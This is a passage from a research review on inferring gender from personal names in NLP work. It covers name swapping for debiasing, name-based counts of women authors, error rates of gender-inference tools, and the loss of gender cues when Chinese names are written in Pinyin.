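½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50,

and the same sum gives 50 for John. The link between "Mary" and "she" survives, because "she" changes along with the name: a swapped "John … he" becomes "Mary … she". The method thus treats "Mary" as it treats "woman". It preserves the name's gender and removes the name's link to nursing.

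Pairing Mary with John requires only that most Marys are women, which a name list can support. If a document is about a man called Mary, the swap turns "Mary … he" into "John … she", so the text still describes someone whose name is unusual for their gender. This use of names is therefore more defensible than GKnow's, which uses the label to judge whether a particular answer is right.

The edited text contains false statements about real people. For example, a swapped biography of a queen describes a king who never existed. This hardly matters for word embeddings, which aren't used to answer questions about history, but it matters a good deal for a chatbot. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also concede that strict pairs impose two genders and leave out non-binary people.

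### Deleting names from biographies

Another option is to remove the names. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. They call first names and pronouns "explicit gender indicators", meaning information that makes it possible to determine gender. In one condition they deleted both, along with titles such as "Mrs".

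However, they took each person's gender from the pronouns rather than the name, reasoning that people usually write such biographies themselves, or someone who knows them does. Deleting names doesn't require anyone to decide whether Alex is a woman, because the program deletes "Alex" either way.

With names and pronouns left in, the simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would find a pool of surgeons even more male than the profession.

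Deleting the indicators narrowed such gaps but didn't close them, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. The gaps still correlated with the share of women in each occupation, though for the simplest classifier the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Another classifier used words such as "husband" and "women" in the remaining text to predict a person's gender with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Removing names therefore doesn't make a text gender-blind, because many other cues remain.

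### Using names without labelling anyone

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, used names to train a fairer classifier without sorting them into female and male. They represented each person's name as a vector *n*, the average of the word embeddings of the first name and the surname. During training, they penalised the classifier if its success with people in the same occupation depended on their names:

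total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (1/C) Σ_c ‖ mean of (pᵢ − p̄_c)(nᵢ − n̄_c) ‖

Here pᵢ is the probability that the classifier assigns to person *i*'s true occupation, and p̄_c and n̄_c are the averages for everyone in occupation *c*. C is the number of occupations, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a name vector is a single number, and two surgeons have +1 and two have −1. If the classifier gives the first two a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.7, the mean is 0.6. Multiplying each surgeon's name value by the difference between their probability and the mean gives −0.1 every time, so the penalty is 0.1. If each pair contains one 0.5 and one 0.7, the products cancel and the penalty is zero. The formula has no term for gender, and it penalises a link with race in the same way if names carry that too. The finished classifier doesn't need a label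 for whether someone named Alex is a woman, so people with ambiguous names can benefit as well.

The benefit was small on the biographies. With names and pronouns left in, the typical gender gap across occupations fell from 0.173 to 0.168, or to 0.165 with a variant that groups similar names into clusters. Deleting names and pronouns without using the penalty lowered the gap to 0.111.

The penalty did much better on a set of income records, where it cut the gap from 0.299 to 0.163. But those records contained no names, so Romanov and colleagues drew a "female" name for each woman and a "male" name for each man. This ties names to gender more closely than in real life. They suggest other reasons for the better result, including that the income records list gender explicitly and have only two classes to predict.

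### When software doesn't see a name as a person

*Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019) tests whether five widely used recognition systems label names as people. The study puts 139 years of US baby names into nine templates, such as "Charlotte is a person", and checks how each system labels the name.

When Mehrabi and colleagues weighted each name by how many babies received it, all five systems missed female names more often than male names. One system, Flair, mistook Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora for places. These were its five most common errors among girls' names from 2018, and they covered 39,471 babies, compared with 20,930 for the five most common errors among boys' names. The training data may partly explain the gap. Women's names made up 42% of the different names in two standard datasets, but 62% in the US records.

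Researchers can show that a system fails on "Charlotte" without knowing the gender of anyone named Charlotte. They need the name list only for the further claim that such failures affect more women than men.

These errors could also undermine name swapping. Hall Maudslay and colleagues processed Wikipedia with CoreNLP, one of the systems that mislabeled Charlotte as a place in Mehrabi's tests. If the name is labeled as a city, it will stay the same while the pronouns are swapped, producing "Charlotte said he was late". This would happen more often with women's names. The problem may be smaller in real articles, which offer more context than a four-word template.

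### What later work has kept

Researchers still use swapping, but recent versions rely less on fixed lists. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that plain swapping produces unnatural text and makes models worse at language. They have a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discard the rewrites for which the smaller model's uncertainty is highest.

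Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, go further and bar personal names from their gender word lists because names such as Jordan can be ambiguous. Leaving names unswapped can bring back the "Mary said he was late" problem, so their improved method has a language model check the grammar and facts of each swapped sentence. It also skips sentences about politics or history, where a swap is likely to create a falsehood. In a sample of 100 sentences, a human judge approved 40% of plain swapping's decisions and 77% of the improved method's.

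The same study also found that models trained further on the edited text often looked less biased than the original models, but much of that improvement also appeared after further training on *unedited* text. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B scored as less biased after training on the unedited text than on the plainly swapped text. Studies that compare a treated model only with the original can therefore attribute to swapping an improvement that any extra training would have produced.

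Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Rewriting History*. They repeated part of the training of the language model OLMo 2, once with the original documents and once with changed pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. Bias was lower with the edited documents, although the only edits the paper describes are to pronouns. In their test, the model had to choose which of two professions a pronoun refers to. The test doesn't involve names, so it can't show whether bias attached to names fell too.

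Researchers still take names from US records. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in AI-assisted student writing, uses the most frequent names in its prompts, citing their "gender-marking reliability". Its list of 100 male names includes Jordan, which is also given to girls.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, instead place 470 names on a scale from almost entirely male to almost entirely female. They cite Hall Maudslay and colleagues among the many who treat names as binary. This is only partly fair, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues' pairing uses each name's gender share, though it still assigns every name to one gender. An and colleagues also reuse the word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to locate gender in embeddings, but drop "Mary" and "John" so that names don't help define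 the measure of gender that is then applied to names.

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) examine names themselves, as Mehrabi's study does. They had six language models choose between pairs of names to fill a blank, and collected 300,000 answers. The models preferred names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male, and gender had the largest effect.

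## Counting women among researchers by their names

Name swapping only requires that most people named Mary are women, but a count of women in a profession can be wrong if some of the Marys it counts are not women. NLP researchers have counted the women in their own field using the ACL Anthology, the online archive of NLP papers, which lists authors' names but not their gender.

### Labelling the authors of the ACL Anthology

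In *He Said, She Said*, Vogel and Jurafsky (2012) studied 12,692 authors of papers from 1965 to 2008. They first assigned genders using name lists for several languages, keeping only names that every list gave to the same gender, and using name endings that mark gender in languages such as Czech. For ambiguous names, they relied on their own knowledge of the authors, photographs on web pages and help from colleagues, especially for Asian names. A baby-name website supplied labels for another 1,287 authors, and 761 remained unlabelled.

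They did this because American name lists are unreliable in an international field. The US census list, for example, gives Jan as a woman's name, but the Jans in the Anthology turned out to be men, since Jan is a common name for men in much of Europe.

Vogel and Jurafsky describe their labelling as mostly manual, but they report labelling only about 1,100 authors from personal acquaintance or photographs. Unless their colleagues labelled thousands more, the gender labels for about three quarters of the authors came from name lists alone.

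They found that 26.5% of the authors were women and 67.5% were men, with 6% unknown. If all the labels are right, the true share of women is between 26.5% and 32.5%, depending on how many of the unknown authors are women. Women's share of each year's authors grew from 13% in 1980 to 27% in 2007. The Stanford NLP Group describes this as an approximate doubling on *Gender in the ACL Anthology*, the web page that distributes the labels. The paper instead reports a 50% increase, based on a fitted trend line that rises from 19.4% to 29.1%.

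According to the web page, the labels from the baby-name website are the most likely to be wrong. The page's only categories are female, male and unknown, so it has none for non-binary people.

*Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (Mohammad, 2020) extended the count to 2019. It kept Vogel and Jurafsky's labels and added two lists of first names, one from US baby-name data and one from 9.3 million author records in PubMed, a database of medical papers. A name qualified only if at least 95% of the people with that name had the same recorded gender.

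This produced labels for 28,682 of 37,733 authors, or 76%. Women were 29.7% of the labelled authors. They were first author, usually the person who does most of the work, on 29.2% of the papers with a labelled first author, and last author, often the most senior, on 25.5% of those with a labelled last author. Mohammad found no improvement in women's share since 2006.

Because 24% of authors have no label, women could be anywhere from 23% to 47% of all authors even if every label is right. Neither extreme is plausible, but the unlabelled authors aren't a random sample. Mohammad notes that the method covers fewer names from outside North America and Europe, and that the proportion of authors without a label has steadily grown. Women's share of all authors could therefore have changed since 2006 even if their share of labelled authors did not.

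Mohammad tested the two added lists against Vogel and Jurafsky's labels, and over 98% of the genders each list assigned matched. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of Vogel and Jurafsky's labels probably came from name lists too. If both sources label a woman called John as a man, the test counts that as a success. Mohammad also describes some authors as having "self-reported" their gender, although Vogel and Jurafsky assigned those labels.

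Mohammad calls the results estimates and acknowledges that they leave out non-binary people and people whose names have no strong association with a gender. The figures also don't separate transgender people from cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. Mohammad considers surveys more inclusive but notes that self-reports are hard to get for historical data.

### The same labels for a second question

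Mohammad also used the labels to study citations. Papers with a female first author had 37.6 citations on average, while those with a male first author had 50.4. The medians were much closer, at 11 and 13, so much of the gap comes from a small number of highly cited papers by men. Papers with a male first author had more citations on average in 54 of 66 research areas, so the gap is unlikely to exist only because women work in less cited areas.

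Gautam and colleagues criticise this study for using the same labels for authors' identity and for readers' perception of them. But Mohammad does give a reason to study perception, which is that researchers often know the people they cite only from their papers, so the gender they infer from a name could influence them unconsciously.

The labels only partly suit each purpose. If Vogel and Jurafsky knew that an author with an ambiguous name was a woman, their label is good evidence of her identity. But it's poor evidence of how readers perceive her gender, since a stranger who sees her name in a bibliography doesn't know she is a woman. A label from a name list is probably better evidence of perception than of identity.

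Which kind of label is better for studying the citation gap depends on what causes the gap, which Mohammad doesn't investigate. If researchers overlook papers whose first author has a woman's name, a man called Mary would lose citations too, and it would make sense to group him with the women. If women instead get fewer citations because they have fewer professional contacts, it would make sense to group him with the men.

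### Objections from the people on the list

Vogel and Jurafsky published their labels next to the authors' names, and other researchers still use them. Gautam and colleagues write that such data misgender some NLP scientists and list some under their deadnames, the names they used before changing them. Citing a personal communication from Sabrina Mielke, they add that some of these scientists have spoken about the harm, but they don't describe individual cases. Three of the critique's four authors are trans, and they expect that popular inference tools could not interpret their names.

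Other researchers have publicly objected to the use of their former names in the scholarly record. In *Publishers changing the names of trans people in their own work*, Tanenbaum (2021) writes that few publishers understood how harmful it was for transgender researchers to remain linked to a previous name throughout their careers. Tanenbaum helped create the first trans-inclusive name-change policy at a major publisher.

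In 2021, the NLP conference NAACL invited authors to report citations that used their former names. Its publication chairs would then ask the citing authors to correct the names before the papers entered the Anthology, but couldn't guarantee that they would comply.

Tanenbaum and NAACL discuss names in publications and citations, not gender labels, but a published list of names and genders can also preserve a former name, and it attaches a gender to that name. The Stanford page invites corrections by email, so someone with a wrong label has to find the list and write to its maintainers. Even then, the correction won't reach copies that other researchers have already added to their own data.

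### Comparing the labels with self-reports

Finding out how often such labels are wrong requires asking people how they identify. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, emailed a survey to scholars who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals. About 14% responded, and 19,924 scholars took part. They then ran the names on the respondents' articles through four gender tools. They counted the label "man" as an error if the person had not identified as a man, and applied the same rule to the label "woman". They excluded names that a tool did not label.

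The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of the people it labelled. It misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men. It was wrong about every non-binary scholar, because "male" and "female" are the only labels it can assign. The best of the four tools had an overall error rate of 4.4%, and all four showed the same general pattern. Raising the confidence required for a label from 50% to 99% still left large differences between groups.

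Some of the differences were much larger than the one between women and men. For example, genderize.io misclassified 43% of Chinese women. Lockhart and colleagues expect the error rates for particular groups to carry over to other populations better than the overall rate, which depends on how many people from each group are in the data.

### What the errors do to a count

Suppose that 40% of the authors in some field are women and 60% are men. The 40% is an assumption, and this sum leaves out non-binary authors, whom the tool can only count wrongly. Let *e* be the error rate for men, so that the rate for women is 3.5*e*. If the overall error rate is 4.6%, then

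0.4 × 3.5e + 0.6 × e = 2e = 4.6%.

The error rate is therefore 2.3% for men and about 8% for women. For 1,000 authors, this gives:

| | Tool's label: woman | Tool's label: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 368 | 32 | 400 |
| Men | 14 | 586 | 600 |
| Total | 382 | 618 | 1,000 |

The measured share of women is 38.2% instead of 40%. The tool mislabels 46 people, but its count of women is only 18 too low, because the 14 men it counts as women partly offset the 32 women it misses.

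This slightly overstates the miscount because the survey's 4.6% appears to include non-binary scholars, all of whom count as errors. Without them, the survey's figures imply error rates of about 6.6% for women and 1.9% for men, and a measured share of 38.5%.

Whether the tool overcounts or undercounts women depends on their share of the field. At error rates of 8% for women and 2.3% for men, the mistakes cancel out when women are 22% of the field. Below that share, the tool overcounts women because mislabeled men outnumber mislabeled women. A field with 10% women, for example, would appear to have 11.3%. A name-based comparison between two fields will therefore tend to understate the difference between them.

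Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the count. If *m* is the measured share of women, and *e*_w and *e*_m are the error rates for women and men, the true share is

w = (m − e_m) / (1 − e_w − e_m).

Putting in 38.2%, 8% and 2.3% gives the original 40%, apart from rounding. But the error rates must come from the population being studied, and finding them requires surveying at least part of it. Lockhart and colleagues recommend doing this, and using names only for totals, not as a variable for each person.

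Mislabelling also affects comparisons between women and men. In the example, 3.6% of the people labelled "woman" are men, and 5.2% of those labelled "man" are women. If the mislabelled people get as many citations as others of their own gender, a true gap of 10 citations will appear as about 9.1.

The damage is harder to predict when a study includes other characteristics. Lockhart and colleagues found that the tool misclassified disabled people more often than others, even among cisgender scholars. In a study of how gender and disability affect careers, differences in labelling could therefore look like differences in careers. The formula above can't correct for this if it uses one pair of error rates for everybody.

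### What to do with uninformative names

Some names, like Miaoran, are weak evidence of gender. If a researcher labels everyone with such a name as the gender most common for it, all the errors for that name go in the same direction. Errors from other names can offset these only if mostly female and mostly male names happen to balance.

Majority labelling is more drastic for names that are missing from every list. In a mostly male field, the most accurate single guess is to label them all "male". Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, found that this guess could match up to 77.5% of the labels for such names, but it mislabels every woman in the group. They also tried Namsor, a paid service that offers a label for every name, and it did little or no better than always answering "male".

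The other common option is to exclude people with uninformative names, as Mohammad's 95% rule does, but this can skew the count. In the part of Vogel and Jurafsky's data that Van Buskirk and colleagues used, 85% of the men but only 78% of the women had common, strongly gendered names. Men were 72.7% of the whole group but 74.5% of those with such names. When Van Buskirk and colleagues used every name they could classify, they got a closer estimate of 73.2%, although the individual labels were less accurate.

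Researchers can also estimate the total number of women by adding up probabilities instead of labeling each person, which lets them include ambiguous names. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of Leslie, supposing that 77% of people with that name are women. Each Leslie then counts as 0.77 of a woman, so 100 Leslies add up to 77 women.

Counting women by name works only if the probabilities assigned to names fit the population being counted. Women are 56% of the American Sociological Association's members, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Suppose 77% of the Leslies in the whole association were women, and women and men called Leslie joined these sections at the same rates as other women and men. Women would then be about 93% of the Leslies in the first section and 56% in the second. Using 77% for both would hide part of the difference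 that the count was meant to measure.

### The case for names as a research tool

Van Buskirk and colleagues argue that name-based classification can be a reliable part of scientific research. They acknowledge that it is "intrinsically fraught" and misgenders some individuals, but think it can reveal important inequalities in large populations. Many earlier studies relied on paid services that don't disclose their methods, so Van Buskirk and colleagues built a free alternative from 36 public sources covering over 150 countries and 500,000 names.

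Their method treats the gender of a name as a matter of cultural consensus, which the sources report with varying accuracy. Each source *n* has a competence *c*ₙ, the probability that it reports the consensus correctly for any given name. For each name, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the sources' reports, first on the assumption that the consensus is female and then on the assumption that it is male:

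F = the product of cₙ for every source that reports "female" and 1 − cₙ for every source that reports "male"

M = the product of 1 − cₙ for every source that reports "female" and cₙ for every source that reports "male"

The probability that the consensus is female is F / (F + M). Suppose two sources report that a name is female and a third that it is male. If all three have a competence of 0.9, F is 0.081 and M is 0.009, so the probability is 90%. If the third source has a competence of 0.6, the probability rises to 98%, because that source's disagreement counts for less.

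Because the competences aren't known in advance, the method starts by setting them all to 0.9 and calculates a consensus for every name. It then resets each source's competence to its average agreement with that consensus, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. No step requires knowing anyone's actual gender. Van Buskirk and colleagues consider this appropriate because they think a name has no true gender and that only the consensus about it can be measured.

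Van Buskirk and colleagues tested the method on three groups of academics, and its labels matched the existing ones about 96% of the time. The match was about 99% for common, strongly gendered names, which 76% to 88% of each group had, and about 70% for weakly gendered names. Four paid services did about as well on the one group where the researchers compared them. A plain average of the 36 sources also did about as well as the full method, so the weighting adds little to the final labels.

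Better methods probably won't raise these figures much. Van Buskirk and colleagues tried to improve the labels for names like Andrea by first guessing each person's country from their full name. This changed only 12% of the labels it could have changed and didn't consistently improve them.

The three groups differ in quality as evidence. In Vogel and Jurafsky's, the labels probably came mostly from name lists. In another, annotators assigned most labels after looking at photographs or personal information online. Only the third, a survey of 7,188 US academics, uses self-reported gender, and Van Buskirk and colleagues dropped the fewer than 1% who chose "Other identity" or declined to answer. Without those respondents, the test can't detect the errors that a two-label method is certain to make on people who are neither women nor men.

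Van Buskirk and colleagues report almost the same accuracy as Lockhart and colleagues, whose error rate of 4.6% means that 95.4% of labels were right. Both teams think that methods are close to the limit of what can be inferred from names, and warn about Chinese names in Roman letters. They differ mainly in their conclusions. Van Buskirk and colleagues emphasise that most people have strongly gendered names and that estimates for whole groups can be close to the truth, while Lockhart and colleagues emphasise how unevenly the remaining errors are distributed.

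Van Buskirk and colleagues explain why a classifier can't always be both unbiased and fair. Its count of women is unbiased if it mislabels equal numbers of women and men, but fairness might require it to mislabel the same percentage of each group. In the example with 400 women and 600 men, a 3% error rate for both groups would mean 12 mislabelled women and 18 mislabelled men, so the count of women would be six too high. Both conditions can hold only if the groups are the same size or the labels are perfect.

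For a rough estimate of women's share of a large field, the evidence favours Van Buskirk and colleagues, provided that most of the names are strongly gendered and the researcher reports who is missing. A bias of one or two points doesn't change the conclusion that far fewer than half of NLP authors are women, but it could easily hide or falsely suggest a small change over time or difference between two groups. Accuracy doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to label people without asking them.

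### People whose names don't follow the convention

Most of the people these tools misclassify are cisgender. The survey's figures imply that cisgender people account for roughly four in five of genderize.io's errors. Some have names given to both girls and boys, and others have names that lose information about gender when written in Roman letters.

Transgender people run a higher risk of being misclassified, but the risk varies a great deal. Genderize.io misclassified 57% of the transgender scholars in the survey, and 92% of those it misclassified were non-binary. This implies an error rate of only about 10% for the transgender women and men, though there were fewer than 50 of them. Their rate was probably lower because many had adopted a name that fits the convention for their gender. A name list will correctly label a trans woman who changes her name from John to Mary and publishes as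 Mary, but it will misgender her based on her former name if the data still contain her old papers under "John".

Many people change their names. In *Name changing and gender*, Pilcher, Deakin-Smith and colleagues analysed 10,665 official name changes in the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2019, and linked some of them to gender transition.

Others choose a name that doesn't indicate a gender. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their names had picked a gender-neutral one. According to *Identity Values of Chosen Names in Transgender and Non Binary Youth*, some non-binary people do this to limit the assumptions others make about them. Transgender and non-binary people in the United States who keep their birth names most often do so because the name is already neutral or because they feel strongly attached to it.

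These choices affect both ways of treating uninformative names. Majority labelling assigns a gender to people who may have picked their name to avoid that. Exclusion doesn't misgender them, but it drops them from the count, along with everyone whose name is merely rare. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that tools report "unknown" names with little data separately from those that plenty of data show to be mixed. A non-binary researcher who goes by Alex would then appear in the results as someone whose name doesn't reveal a gender, rather than someone whose name has too little data.

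## Chinese names and the limits of name lists across languages

"Alex" is weak evidence of gender because parents give the name to both girls and boys. Many Chinese names become weak evidence when written in Latin letters, because several different names, some typical of women and others of men, share the same spelling. International journals and databases mostly use the Latin spelling, so it is usually the only form available to match against a name list.

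### What the Latin spelling leaves out

Chinese parents usually choose one or two characters for a given name based on their meaning and sound, rather than picking an existing name like Mary or John. Readers infer gender from the characters. According to Complexity Science Hub's *This is Not My Gender*, an interactive website, the character for "beautiful" is common in women's names and the one for "strong" in men's, while "good" appears in both. The inference can fail even for a reader of Chinese. Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, is a man, but both characters of his given name are more common in women's names.

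Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, records only the sound, and most Western publications leave out the tone marks. *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (Du and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of 妍 ("beautiful"), which is common in women's names, and 炎 ("flame"), which is common in men's. Both become "Yan", and tone marks wouldn't distinguish them because both are pronounced *yán*.

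Many Chinese given names share a Pinyin spelling. The records of 58 million people that Du and Zhang used contain 560,706 different given names in characters but only 65,971 in Pinyin, an average of about 8.5 names per spelling. To estimate how much information about gender survives in Pinyin, the Complexity Science Hub took a gender score for each character and gave each syllable the average score of its characters. According to the project's notes, *About Not My Gender*, the syllable averages explain only 24% of the variation in the characters' scores. That figure is for single characters, and a name with two syllables provides somewhat more information about gender.

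Du and Zhang also compare how well software can guess gender from Chinese characters and from Pinyin. With the same training records and 9,800 test names, the best method they cite for characters was right 81.5% of the time, and their own method for Pinyin 71.7%. Romanisation, the change to Latin letters, therefore lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. Du and Zhang describe the problem as almost solved for anyone who knows the characters, which seems too strong when nearly one label in five is still wrong.

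Software can't easily recover the lost characters. When Du and Zhang replaced each Pinyin name with its most likely characters and guessed gender from those, accuracy was 68.3%, worse than the roughly 72% they got from the syllables alone. The replacement keeps only one of the possible sets of characters. Their own method trains a model that takes only Pinyin as input to imitate one that takes the characters. Its accuracy was 73.4% when they trained it on names from the same source as the test, and 71.7% when they trained it on the 58 million records, all from Guangdong province. One possible reason is that naming customs differ between regions and generations, so a huge list from one province can be less useful than a small one from the population being studied.

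Van Buskirk and colleagues concluded that name-based methods were close to their limit. Du and Zhang call this conclusion one-sided because it neglects Chinese, but the gains from their method also shrank as they added training data.

### How tools labelled 10,000 Chinese names

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave 10,000 Pinyin names to three language models and two older tools. The names come from a dataset of about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies, which gives the share of women among people with each name. Pipal and colleagues drew 2,500 names from each of four bands: over 80% women, 50% to 80%, 20% to 50%, and under 20%, so ambiguous names are more common in the sample than in China.

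They report each tool's coverage and score the names it labelled in two ways. *Majority agreement* is how often the label matches the gender of most people with the name. *Individual accuracy* is how often the label would be right for a randomly chosen person with the name. If 70% of people with a name are women, the label "female" scores 1 for majority agreement and 0.7 for individual accuracy.

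Individual accuracy has a ceiling, because any single label is wrong for some bearers of a name that both sexes use. If *fᵢ* is the share of women among the bearers of name *i*, the best possible score for *n* names is

ceiling = (1/n) Σᵢ max(fᵢ, 1 − fᵢ).

For three names whose bearers are 95%, 70% and 45% women, labeling each name with its majority gender is right for 95%, 70% and 55% of people, so the highest possible accuracy is about 73%. For the 10,000 names it is 79.7%, so even a tool that always chose the majority gender would mislabel about one person in five.

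| Tool | Coverage | Majority agreement | Individual accuracy | Ceiling for the labelled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| gender (R package) | 3.8% | 56.5% | 55.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 84.2% |

The language models look much better than Genderize.io, but they labelled far fewer names. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each agreed with the majority 85.4% of the time, so Haiku's advantage came entirely from which names it labelled. Gemini still agreed with the majority more often than Genderize.io on the 2,308 names that both labelled, at 87.7% against 80.9%.

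Setting Genderize.io's optional country field to China raised majority agreement from 70.4% to 73.7% but reduced coverage from 79.3% to 50.0%. As a result, the number of names for which the tool gave the majority gender fell from about 5,580 to about 3,690. Pipal and colleagues don't compare the results with and without the setting on the same names, so some of the gain in agreement may come from leaving out harder ones.

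No tool did well on the most ambiguous names, where the majority gender makes up between 50% and 60% of the people with that name. Every tool's individual accuracy was between 50.9% and 52.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 55.5% for the highest possible accuracy. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger one might do better on other names, but on these it could gain only four or five points.

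However, ambiguity explains only part of the low coverage. For half the names in the sample, over 80% of bearers have the same gender. Gemini labelled 37% of these names and Haiku 12%. A better list or model could label many more.

Results for actual people are similar. In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) tested three tools on 11,999 marathon finishers who had reported their own gender. The tools gave a wrong label or none to 23% to 28% of Chinese runners' names, compared with 0.4% to 2.4% of European runners' names. Genderize.io correctly labeled 74% of the Chinese runners, which almost exactly matches its individual accuracy in Pipal's study when each name is weighted by its number of bearers. The 64.8% in the table therefore understates its accuracy for a typical group of Chinese people.

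### What happens when a model answers "Unknown"

The models almost never refused outright to guess a gender, but the instructions let them answer "Unknown", and how often they did depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In a trial with 200 names, Haiku assigned a gender to 8% under the standard instructions. When Pipal and colleagues instead asked which gender a name is more commonly associated with, Haiku assigned one to every name, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 55%.

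Dropping unlabelled names can skew a count, and it would badly skew one based on these answers. By design, half of the 10,000 names belong mostly to women. The study's figures imply that Gemini labelled about 2,320 names "female" and 520 "male". A researcher who dropped the "Unknown" answers and counted the rest would find that 82% of the names were women's. Haiku's labels would give 69%, and Genderize.io's 56%.

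Most of Gemini's error comes from which names it labelled. It labelled about 42% of the mostly female names but only 15% of the mostly male ones. Even if every label had been right, 74% of the labelled names would have been women's.

Pipal and colleagues study this kind of distortion directly, though for race and not gender. They had the models guess the race of 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records the race that people report. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Haiku's labels put the gap at 10.3 years. The error can be split into two parts:

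total error = (gap from Haiku's labels − true gap among the voters it labelled) + (true gap among the voters it labelled − true gap among all voters)

The part in the first brackets, about 1.6 years, comes from wrong labels. The remaining 4.4 years come from missing labels. Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" averaged 55 years old, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so the Black voters who remained were younger than Black voters overall.

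Knowing how often Haiku mislabels or skips people of each race wouldn't fix this error, because the voters it skipped differ in age from others of the same race. Pipal and colleagues almost eliminated the error by using another tool to label the missing voters. But the combined labels understated the gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration by about half, because many were wrong.

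A study of Chinese researchers could go wrong in the same way. If a model mainly recognised women's names that were in fashion decades ago, the women it labelled would be older than average and would probably have more citations. Pipal and colleagues, like Lockhart and colleagues, recommend checking labels on people whose identity is known. They also want researchers to report how many people in each group have no label.

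### Whose names count in equity measures

A name list can cover some languages much better than others. In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) ran the names of 4.5 million scientists through gender-guesser, a free tool based on a list of first names. It assigned a gender to around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones.

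These percentages measure coverage, not accuracy. They also don't separate names that the list marks as shared by both sexes from names that aren't on it. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the loss of gender cues in transliteration, the conversion of a name from one script to another. This explanation fits Chinese names, but Indonesian already uses Latin letters, so the low figure for Indonesian names must have another cause, such as a list that leaves most of them out. Three other sources of gender labels produced a similar gap between Western and East Asian names.

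The gap matters when people act on the numbers. Some scientists now include a citation diversity statement in their papers, which reports the share of cited authors who are women, as estimated from names. Suppose a reference list has 100 authors, and a tool recognises the names of 70 men and 20 women but not those of the other ten, who are Chinese women. The tool counts 20 women. Replacing the ten Chinese women with ten British women whose names it recognises would raise the count to 30, although the number of women cited would stay the same.

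Wang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they compared 216 papers that had such a statement with 432 similar papers that didn't. In papers with a statement, 30.8% of cited authors had recognisably female names, compared with 23.8% in the others. The share of recognisably male names was about the same, while names without a recognised gender were 8.6 points less common in papers with a statement, after adjusting for field, year and similar factors. Chinese names were 3.2 points less common.

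The paper concludes that women with East Asian names receive fewer citations in papers with these statements. That is plausible, but the data can't establish it because nobody knows how many authors with unrecognised names are women. Authors who write such statements may also differ from others in ways the matching didn't account for.

Two experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In one, 750 Americans chose six scholars to feature in a real Facebook advertisement, from profiles that gave each scholar's first name in Latin letters, field and university. Half then learned what percentage of their choices were women, and everyone chose a seventh scholar. The feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman as the seventh from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who picked an East or Southeast Asian woman was 8.2% without feedback and 10.8% with it, a difference that could easily be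 due to chance.

Americans may be unfamiliar with Asian names, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,500 people from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany. Feedback raised the rate at which Chinese and Korean participants chose Western women from 7.8% to 17.7%, but raised the rate at which they chose Chinese and Korean women only from 8.1% to 9.0%. Chinese participants were no more likely than others to respond to feedback by choosing a Chinese woman.

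This suggests that readers who know the language can't reliably recognize a woman's name from its Latin spelling either. The experiment didn't show Chinese participants the same names in characters, which would have been a more direct test, but it is still evidence about what readers infer from a name. Someone reading the characters would recognize many Chinese women's names as female, but an international reader, or a Chinese reader who sees only the Pinyin, would not.

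Similar problems could affect official statistics, because the patent offices of the United Kingdom and the United States both estimate inventors' gender from their names. Some studies leave out East Asian names altogether, so they don't count women with those names.

### When two tools disagree about Persian names

Names are especially useful for studying gender bias in Persian, because Persian pronouns don't mark gender and so can't be used to tell whether a model's output favours men or women. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four language models to suggest names for people described only by a profession, field of study, favourite colour or sport. This produced about 38,000 Persian names and as many English ones. Because the names don't belong to real people, researchers only need to determine which gender each name conventionally suggests.

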